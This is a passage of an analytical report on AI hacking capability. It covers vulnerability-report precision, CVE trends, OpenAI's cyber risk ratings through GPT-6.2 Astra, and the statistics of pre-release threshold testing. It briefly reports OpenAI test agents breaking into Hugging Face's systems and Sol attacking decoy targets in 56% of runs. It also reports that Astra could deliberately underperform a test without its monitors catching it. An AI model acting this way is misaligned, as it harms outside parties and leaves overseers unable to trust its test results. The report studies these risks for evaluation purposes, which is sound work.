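| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person lays out |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
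| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Also chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods |

A second scale grades precision, the share of results that are right. At C0 most results are wrong, and the system gets no credit for its autonomy. At C1 most are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. At C3 they meet the C2 standard on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years.

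XBOW's penetration-testing system was the first rated A4 for finding vulnerabilities, in June 2025. Companies on HackerOne had judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine. Another 174 of its 1,060 reports were still open, so the final rate could end up anywhere from 60% to 77%.

However, XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them to the companies. The autonomy scale ignores checks that people make after the system finishes, and the precision figure covers only the reports the companies received. The 72% therefore measures XBOW's system and its staff together, and the system's own rate could be much lower. The selective-publication explanation predicts this weakness. Lbath and colleagues disclose it and note that without XBOW's result, the first system at A4 would date from August 2025, when a system for checking Android apps had 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed.

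Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Mythos Preview, or about 1,590, according to an assessment published by Anthropic. If the same precision applied to the scan of curl, the chance that at most one of the five findings was correct would be about 0.04%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the curl result. The code, the search method or the standard for a vulnerability must have differed, and probably all three did.

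Systems other than Mythos Preview have also reached high precision. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a product that anyone can buy. Galea Curmi and Wilde's harness, using the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 94.5% on a production codebase. These are among the best published results, though. The map records when any system first reached each level, so it shows what the leading systems can do, not the average for all the AI reports that maintainers receive.

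### What precision leaves out

Missed flaws have no effect on precision. They do lower recall, the share of existing flaws that a tool finds:

recall = correct reports / (correct reports + missed flaws)

A scanner that makes only one report has a precision of 100% if that report is correct, even if the program contains fifty other flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software, but curl's June release gives a rough idea for that project. Measured against those 18 vulnerabilities, the Mythos scan's recall, the share of existing flaws it found, could have been as low as 6%. It would be lower still if curl also contained flaws that nobody had found by June.

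Precision on selected findings also doesn't measure how a model behaves on safe code. Some of AISLE's small models, for example, kept reporting a flaw after it was fixed.

The share of reports that maintainers fix does not measure how many are correct, because many unfixed reports may be correct and still waiting. By November 2026 maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed, but only 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. Maintainers fixed only 26% of reports within 90 days from Syzbot, an automatic system that reported Linux kernel bugs long before language models could. Google's Big Sleep sends far fewer reports, and maintainers have fixed 82 of its 87. Careful selection before reporting seems to raise the share that gets fixed, although these programmes also differ in their targets and in how long maintainers have had to respond.

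### Twice as many CVE records

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, about 2.3 times the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. A handful of well-publicised AI discoveries would hardly have changed the total number of known vulnerabilities.

In each quarter of 2026, between 2.4% and 2.8% of these records named an AI system as the finder. That came to 2,290 records by the end of October, up from 268 in all of 2025. Even if nobody would otherwise have found any of those 2,290 flaws, they would account for less than 5% of the increase of about 50,000.

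AI's true contribution is almost certainly larger. Only 43% of the records from 2026 name a finder, and people who used AI often don't say so. By the spring, nearly every report to curl involved AI, but reporters rarely named the tool. The timing also fits, since the rise and the arrival of new finders both came in the same year as much better models. Finders with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits in 2026, after their share had fallen every year since 2022.

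None of this shows how much of the rise came from AI. Organisations decide for themselves when to issue a CVE record and what to put in it. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three records, while some other browser makers issue none for flaws they find themselves. Two thirds of the overall increase came from six issuers, including Microsoft, Oracle and the Linux kernel, so a few changes in practice could greatly alter the total. Publicity may also have led people to search harder with ordinary tools. But a single policy change probably didn't cause the rise, because records increased for every type of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers.

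The new records do not appear to be padded with minor flaws. The share rated critical or high severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and the rise remains when comparing the same issuers and types of flaw. Records that name an AI system had about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers. curl's long run of low-severity findings is therefore not typical of the public record as a whole.

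### Academic papers err in the other direction

Companies have reason to publish their best results, but academic papers often understate what AI can do, because their tests use older models or weak set-ups. *Frontier Lag* compares models on a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Among 12,668 papers, the typical model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

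The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't report test dates, so the audit had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on Epoch AI's scale, the gap was only 3.52 points. Just 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on, although that setting alone nearly tripled GPT-5's score on CyberGym. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

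*Frontier Lag* covers medicine, law, coding, education and science, but not cybersecurity, and it does not show that any particular result would change with a newer model. Still, security research faces the same pressures, since a paper can take a year to appear and the best models may be expensive or restricted. A weak set-up can also give misleading results with a current model, as it did in Meta's 2024 test.

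Averaging a company's best discovery with an academic's failed test doesn't cancel out the bias in each, because the two usually involve different models, tools and targets.

### How much survives in each year

These are the records with a denominator, or enough information to estimate one. A dash means that nobody published the figure.

| Record | Judged by | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
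|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl, all submissions, early 2025 | curl's maintainers | about 54 | about 5% | – |
| XBOW on HackerOne, to June 2025 | The companies tested, after review by XBOW | 886 | 72% | – |
| curl, ZeroPath and AISLE scans, 2025 | curl's maintainers | 809 | – | about 15% |
| curl, Mythos scan, May 2026 | curl's maintainers | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Mythos Preview, assessed findings, 2026 | Independent firms | 1,752 | 90.6% | – |
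| curl, OSS Scanner, November 2026 | curl's maintainers | 45 | 11% | 91% |

Selective publication describes most AI output in 2025 well. Published discoveries were usually real but far from typical, since curl's maintainers found nothing to fix in about 85% of what two specialised companies sent them. The exceptions were systems that tested their own findings or had staff to sort them. XBOW's 72% and the 97% for Android apps are too high, over too many reports, to be a few lucky hits, so good results were possible in 2025 with enough checking by machines or people.

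In 2026 the explanation fails for the central claim that AI finds large numbers of real flaws. Mozilla fixed hundreds of them, independent firms confirmed about 1,590, and even at curl nine out of ten reports in the latest list pointed to something wrong. The claim that these flaws are vulnerabilities is less well supported. A reader should discount the claimed number by about a tenth for the assessed Mythos findings, but by almost nine tenths for the OSS Scanner's curl list. The right discount for a new announcement depends on how thoroughly others have already searched the code and on who decides what counts as a vulnerability.

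## OpenAI's cyber risk ratings from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI defined its hacking thresholds in April 2025 and rated each of its main models against them in 2026. Within seven months, the rating of its newest model at the time rose from below High to Critical. Because the definitions came before the ratings and most of the dates are public, the ratings are a good test of whether a developer can recognise in time that a model has reached a threshold.

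### What counts as High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can reach either of the framework's hacking thresholds in one of two ways. A "hardened" target is one with strong defences.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First route | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, without human help |
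| Second route | Automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Main concern | Many more attacks of existing kinds | Catastrophe caused by a single attacker |
| Safeguards | Tight security around the model, protection against misuse before release, and protection against the model's own unwanted actions before large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases the model, and a halt to development until OpenAI has set standards for them |

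The definitions contain no numbers, so someone has to judge how many systems count as "many". OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it sets beforehand. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to top management.

OpenAI's testing rules address the elicitation gap by calling for the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

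### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI based this planning assumption on the jump in capture-the-flag scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Two months later, on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed three "canary" thresholds that serve as early warnings.

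The three tests were professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, a set of cyber ranges, and CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications with known flaws but gets no description of the flaws. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because its ranges have weaker defenses than real networks.

OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High for lack of consistency, which CVE-Bench measures. GPT-5.3-Codex tied with it on the capture-the-flag tasks and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. Each model had three attempts at each of the 34 CVE-Bench challenges, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, too few to show that either model was better. A few attempts may therefore have decided whether a model was rated High.

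The cyber ranges gave clearer evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex worked out key technical details that OpenAI had to give earlier models before they could succeed. But a pass requires only one success in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at a scenario would pass it 56% of the time.

GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March and passed 11 scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) again treats the model as High because OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level.

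Irregular's tests had given less cause for concern in February. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. It succeeded 72% of the time on vulnerability research, compared with 75% and 80% for two older models, although those ran in a different harness. But GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 11 long scenarios a month later, and GPT-5.5 solved 7 in April. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), Irregular concludes that GPT-5.5 may remove some bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, which is close to the definition of High. By that standard, OpenAI's precaution came about eleven weeks before its outside tester saw good evidence for it.

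A developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out an ability doesn't need to measure that ability precisely. This guards against tests missing a real gain, as OpenAI's own tests may have with GPT-5. But legitimate users then face restrictions that may prove unnecessary. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent some risky requests to a weaker model and required people who often did sensitive security work to verify their identity.

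### How OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, OpenAI also tried to show that the model was below Critical. It used an internal test called VulnLMP, in which a model searches real, hardened software, including browsers, for several days and follows many leads in parallel. A crash counts only as a lead. To count as a success, an exploit has to pass checks that the testers control.

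OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 found credible memory errors, some of which gave it partial control of the program, but never completed an exploit. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was poor at choosing which leads to pursue and at turning crashes into something an attacker could use.

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical, with nearly the same explanation. It first gave the model this rating for a preview release and kept it in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July. Sol gained partial control through one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to cause a crash. In Chromium and Firefox, it found the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete one. OpenAI warned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

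VulnLMP comes close to what Heelan asked for in January, because it uses real and difficult targets. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of campaigns or tokens, so readers can't work out the highest success rate consistent with the failures. If 20 campaigns all failed, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

Outside testers gave no strong reason to disagree with the rating. Irregular found Sol about as capable as GPT-5.5 or slightly better. AISI saw a larger gain, with Sol finishing The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But AISI concluded only that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

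OpenAI also wrote that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an opportunity that might shrink. Anthropic had written much the same about Opus 4.6 a month before it announced Mythos Preview. Both companies predicted the direction of change but not its speed, and each company's next major model was far better at building exploits.

### Four weeks from doubt to release

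On 7 August, 29 days after it published Sol's system card, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the tests had taken place over the previous few days and that OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and started monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

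OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, went further and stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking skills.

Unlike Sol, Astra was able to build a complete exploit for a hardened browser that broke out of the sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and to combine several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. It also found and used two zero-days during a test meant to cover 20 vulnerabilities that were already public.

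Better elicitation alone is unlikely to explain the change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol and Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber, a benchmark of real systems with no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

But some of Irregular's results make the Critical rating less certain. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest class, "Elite", and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular had also turned off the browser's sandbox for its test, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw. The rating therefore depends heavily on tests by OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI describes those tests for one browser and one operating system, while the definition of Critical calls for "many" systems. If the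 rating is wrong, OpenAI erred on the side of caution by rating the risk too high. The two companies' results may differ because OpenAI's experts gave Astra more time and more subagents than Irregular did, or because the companies mean different things by "hardened".

Sol's own score on FrontierCyber also changed between the two reports, from 19 of 197 challenges solved in July (about 10%) to 34 of 226 in September (about 15%). Irregular may have changed the tasks or the set-up, and chance could account for much of the rise. Only the lower figure was available when OpenAI placed Sol below Critical.

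GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, also has a Critical rating, according to AISI's report of 1 December. This shows that OpenAI had assigned the rating by then, but not whether it did so before release.

| Model | Rating | What OpenAI concluded | When the rating became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | Could not rule out High | At release, 5 February |
| GPT-5.4 | High | Could not rule out High | At release, 5 March |
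| GPT-5.5 | High | Below Critical | At release, 23 April |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Below Critical | With the preview, before 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Meets the Critical threshold | 1 September, two days before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Meets the Critical threshold | By 1 December, order not established |

For the first four models, OpenAI must have settled the rating internally before release, because each one launched with safeguards designed for High.

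OpenAI recognised Astra's rating before release, and the first public warning came almost four weeks before the launch. But its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when the August results came in, and OpenAI does not say how long the model had had these skills. Some precautions were in place by then only because a security incident in July had led OpenAI to pause certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August, when its new security requirements were in place.

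Later ratings may be harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. This would matter a great deal for a model whose low scores kept it below a threshold. It doesn't suggest that Astra hid anything in its hacking tests, where it did well enough for a Critical rating.

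### Zero Energy: from no successes to success in every completed run

On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models took over a simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

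The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the result shows what they can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. There were no active defenders to notice and stop the intrusion. A set-up error also made the task easier than AISI intended by giving the models extra access at the start. If Sol also had this access, the error can't explain the gap between the models. Counting only completed runs could also raise the success rate, depending on why the others stopped.

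A rise in score from zero to full success is strong confirmation that capability has improved, because luck can't plausibly explain so large a change. It is much less useful as an advance warning. Suppose, as in the invented example of a ten-step browser exploit, that a model has the same chance of completing every step, but that the range has 30 steps and allows no retries.

| Success at each step | Success on the whole range | Chance that ten runs all fail |
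|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 90% | 4% | 65% |
| 95% | 21% | 9% |
| 98% | 55% | 0.04% |
| 99.5% | 86% | practically zero |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% has halved its errors, but it will probably still fail all ten runs. If it halves its errors three more times, it will finish the range in about two runs out of three. Intermediate scores appear only within a narrow band of skill, and a developer that releases a much better model every two or three months can skip that band. Sol's score of zero therefore doesn't show how close it was to succeeding.

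On another AISI range, Doing Life, Sol never reached the end but got to step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Together with Sol's 7 out of 10 on The Last Ones, this suggested in July that models might soon complete harder ranges, but not whether that would take two months or a year. The Zero Energy result came out almost three months after Astra's release, too late to inform OpenAI's decision.

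### An accident and a discovery during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skill. The test caused harm outside OpenAI, although capability tests are supposed to reveal dangers before they reach the outside world.

OpenAI had warned in its framework in 2025 that a model rated High might get around technical limits such as sandboxes if it could also act on its own for long periods. But it did not contain this test well enough, and it says it introduced strict controls to address weaknesses that the incident exposed. Such tests can be riskier than ordinary use because testers remove the refusals and other protections that customers' models have, in order to measure a model's full ability. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in.

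Afterwards, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI found that, without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The test measures whether a model will break the rules, which a hacking threshold doesn't cover. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Its public accounts of Astra do not make clear how well protected Hugging Face's systems were, so the incident is weak evidence about whether the agents had reached either threshold.

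The second case is a discovery in cryptography. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and have not named the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

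Both companies benefit if people think their models are powerful, but the claim has some outside support. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a US briefing, that the discovery is new and valid.

Because the companies made these discoveries before release, governments and businesses have some time to prepare. But the tests behind OpenAI's ratings mostly cover flaws in particular programs and attacks on particular networks. They include cryptography mainly as puzzles with known answers, and were not designed to look for weaknesses like the ones the companies found. A weakness in a widely used algorithm could affect every program that relies on it, so a model might pose a serious danger that its test scores would not reflect.

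The discoveries don't show that either company was surprised by what its model could do. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts the work took, how much experts helped, or whether models already on sale could repeat it, in which case the warning came too late for those models.

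## What each explanation implies for spotting a critical threshold before release

Before releasing a model, a developer checking whether it has crossed a critical threshold has to allow for what outsiders will later get it to do. How much to allow depends on why outsiders found more in earlier cases than pre-release tests did.

| Case | Known before release | What changed | Size of the gain | Best explanation |
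|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naptime, 2024 | Most models scored 0 on Meta's buffer overflow tasks | Harness, then attempts | GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.05 to 1.00 | Elicitation gap |
| o3 and the Linux kernel, 2025 | Below High, with no reported search of real code | Target and attempts | One new flaw, apparently in 1 of 100 runs | Mostly elicitation |
| GPT-5 and XBOW, 2025 | About as good at hacking as o3 | Model, in XBOW's existing harness | 55% to 79% | Undecided |
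| AI scans of curl, 2025 | Not applicable | Maintainers published the failures too | About 15% of 809 reports were real problems | Selective publication |
| Mythos Preview's exploits, 2026 | Opus 4.6 rarely built a working exploit | Model | 15 to 157 of 898 flaws | Jump in ability, perhaps a surprise |
| Older models on the Mythos flaws, 2026 | Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in 8 of 8 runs | Harness | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Elicitation gap |
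| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Its predecessor, Sol, was below Critical | Model | No success to success in every completed run of Zero Energy | Jump in ability, which OpenAI reported before release |

The harness, the target and the number of attempts explain most of the gains up to 2025. The two big jumps of 2026 each came with a new model, and each time the developer reported the jump before any general release.

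### A warning rule with a safety margin

Let s be the score that a developer measures, T the score that marks the threshold, and m a safety margin. The developer raises the alarm if

s + m ≥ T

Suppose outsiders eventually raise the model's score from s to s + g. With a margin m and a threshold T, the rule misses a dangerous model if s + m < T ≤ s + g and gives a false alarm if s + g < T ≤ s + m. Take a hypothetical threshold of 50% and a model that scores 20%. A margin of 20 points gives no alarm, which is a mistake if outsiders later add 35 points. A margin of 35 points would catch this model, but would also give an alarm for every other model that scores at least 15%, even if outsiders could add only 5 points.

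OpenAI follows a version of this rule when it treats a model as High or Critical because it cannot rule that rating out. Its experts judge the margin rather than calculate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI writes that it accounts for the chance of better elicitation but doesn't give the size of the margin.

### Margins for weak elicitation

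If better elicitation explains the gains, a developer can measure the gain, g, on earlier models and use it as the margin for the next one. That works only if g stays roughly the same across models, but gains from better harnesses vary widely. If the threshold were 70% on Naptime's buffer overflow tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain of 3 points on a single attempt would be too small a margin to catch GPT-4 Turbo, which went from 2% to 71%. Using GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 69 points as the margin would flag any model that scored at least 1%.

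The direction of the error isn't predictable either, since stronger models gained more in Naptime but less in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study. If the developer tests the new model in several good harnesses, the margin only has to cover what a better harness might add.

Gains from larger budgets are more regular. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of points. If b is the gain per doubling, the margin for an attacker whose budget is R times the test's is

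m = b × log₂(R)

In AISI's illustration, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so b, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. At the same rate, an attacker with 200 million tokens, two more doublings, would reach about 41%. A developer with a threshold of 40% should therefore raise an alarm when the model reaches 30% at 50 million tokens.

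The developer has to measure b on the new model, because newer models gain more from each doubling of the computing budget. It also has to start with a large enough budget. AISI found that the computing an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled human. With too small a budget, a model can score zero on all the long tasks, and doubling the budget may not change that. The developer would then estimate b as zero on the long tasks, where the margin matters most.

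### When the next model jumps

According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found that elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than the model version did. The 2026 exploit tests showed the opposite. Extra hours barely raised Opus 4.6's score, while changing the model raised the score tenfold.

A margin based on past progress is too small for such a jump. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6 came out. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete should grow by about a third in two months (2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.34). Mythos Preview substantially exceeded the trend, so a margin that allowed for growth of a third would have been far too small.

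The evaluators were also surprised. AISI had expected its Zero Energy test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network that had been through a security design review. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), so the phrase "every completed run" excludes no failures by the model.

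But a jump affects the reliability of a test of the new model much less than that of a forecast made from the old one. The measured score s had already jumped when OpenAI tested Astra, so OpenAI could see the jump without using a margin from Sol. Forecasts still matter because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, before there is a finished model to test.

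Measures that rise gradually can warn of a jump that a pass-or-fail score would miss. In AISI's tests of seven models from August 2024 to February 2026, the best run on The Last Ones stopped at step 22 of 32, so a pass-or-fail score would have stayed at zero for eighteen months. Meanwhile, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8. Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish. AISI reported that this model showed "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on AISI's ranges.

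Step counts have a weakness of their own, because one hard step can stop a model that has kept pace until then. On The Last Ones, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A developer also has to choose its warning measures in advance, because after a jump it can nearly always find one that rose gradually. In Irregular's comparison of Sol and Astra, the size of the improvement depended on the measure. Astra did enormously better than Sol on easy challenges against real systems, and its success rate on medium ones was 30%, compared with Sol's 15%. On simulated network attacks, Sol had already scored 94%, so Astra had little room to improve and scored 100%. Evasion tasks left plenty of room, but Astra scored 52% to Sol's 51%.

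### One success or many

If people mainly publish rare successes, a developer's modest score may be close to the model's usual performance, and the developer's tests may be sounder than the headlines suggest. Whether that is reassuring depends on how often an attacker needs the model to succeed.

Some thresholds require only one success, which enough attempts can make likely even if each attempt has only a tiny chance p of succeeding. For thresholds that require reliability, p has to be high.

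Looking for a zero-day in downloaded software is a clear case of the first kind. An attacker can fail thousands of times in private and needs only one exploit that works. A genuine success therefore matters even if the report of it left out 99 failures, because those failures affect only how much the exploit cost to find. AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular called cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a success rate of 1%, the cost per success is $1,000. AISI advises calculating it at several budgets. It falls at first as longer runs begin to succeed, then rises when extra time only prolongs runs that have already gone wrong.

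A model with a lower overall score can also find the one flaw that matters. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities across 24 combinations of model and harness. The best combination found only 60.4% of them in two runs, and 38 were each found by only one model.

Breaking into a live network is closer to the second kind, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and end the attack. AISI notes that its early ranges had no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so they allow more failures than a well-defended company would. For such attacks, the unreported number of attempts matters a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%. The early Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

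Developers can report both how many tasks are within a model's reach and its "reliability", the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, as McFadyen and colleagues do. Newer models improved on both measures in AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with larger gains on the harder ones. OpenAI's definition of Critical involves both, since developing one exploit takes a single success but developing them for "many" hardened systems requires some reliability.

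### Fifty failures against a thousand attempts

Suppose a developer makes 50 independent attempts to exploit a target and all fail. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is then about 6% per attempt (3/50). An attacker with the same model can make 1,000 attempts and has software that recognises a working exploit.

| True success rate | Chance that 50 test attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
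|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 61% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 99.95% | 1% |

At the upper bound, the attacker can expect 58 working exploits in 1,000 attempts. Even a model with a 1% success rate would, more often than not, fail all 50 of the developer's attempts, and it would then almost certainly succeed at least once for the attacker. Fifty failures are therefore very weak evidence that a model won't succeed once in 1,000 attempts. They are good evidence that it isn't reliable, because a model that succeeds half the time would almost never fail 50 times in a row.

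To bound the attacker's chance of success at q over k attempts, the developer needs n failures in a row, where

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

With k = 1,000, and at AISI's average of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, this gives:

| Bound on the attacker's chance of success | Failed test attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 4,300 | $43,000 |
| 10% | about 28,400 | $284,000 |
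| 1% | about 298,000 | $3 million |

The developer has to make many more attempts than the attacker, and these figures cover only one target. Detecting a dangerous model costs much less than confirming that a model is safe, because the developer can stop and raise the alarm at the first success. If the true success rate is 1%, that takes 100 attempts on average and costs about $1,000.

The calculation assumes independent attempts. If the attacker learns from failures, even 298,000 failed tests in the original set-up would not guarantee the bound.

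### Forecasting rare successes from small samples

Since direct tests take so many attempts, researchers have tried to predict rare successes from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the ten test queries with the highest chance of producing a forbidden answer. That chance can be above zero even if no sampled answer was harmful.

Let p be the highest chance expected among n queries. The method assumes that −ln(p) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest chance is 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. Then −ln(p) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest chance is about 5% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

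The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that close 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

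A tenfold error is large near a threshold. If the forecast success rate is 0.1% per attempt, the true rate could be 0.01% or 1%, and an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts could be 10% or almost 100%. The study did not cover hacking, and its simulated attackers did not adapt to failures. Most of its tests also calculated the chance of a fixed answer directly from the model's word probabilities, which a developer can't do for a hacking run with hundreds of actions. The developer would have to estimate the chance of success from repeated runs, and if they all fail, there is no trend to extrapolate.

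Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict the share of tasks a model will solve given up to 1,000 attempts at each. The average success rate isn't enough to predict this, because a model that solves every task 5% of the time will solve practically all of them in 1,000 attempts, while one that always solves the same 5% of tasks and no others will stay at 5%.

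The usual method fits a line to the results for small numbers of attempts and extends it to larger numbers. Kazdan and colleagues object that these results are not independent, because they all come from the same samples, and that the curve may change shape as attempts increase. They instead estimate how success rates vary between tasks by fitting a beta-binomial distribution to the number of successes on each task. They also use more of their samples on the hardest tasks, because success over many attempts depends mainly on tasks with success rates near zero. Their predictions were much closer than those of older methods to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem. Like the worked example, their method assumes a fixed success rate for each task and leaves out attackers who learn from feedback.

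### Longer tests and outside testers

Raising the token limit is the simplest remedy for weak elicitation, and AISI found that it requires no particular skill. On AISI's cyber ranges, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A large company could afford this. At $10 a run, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag set would cost about $3,600.

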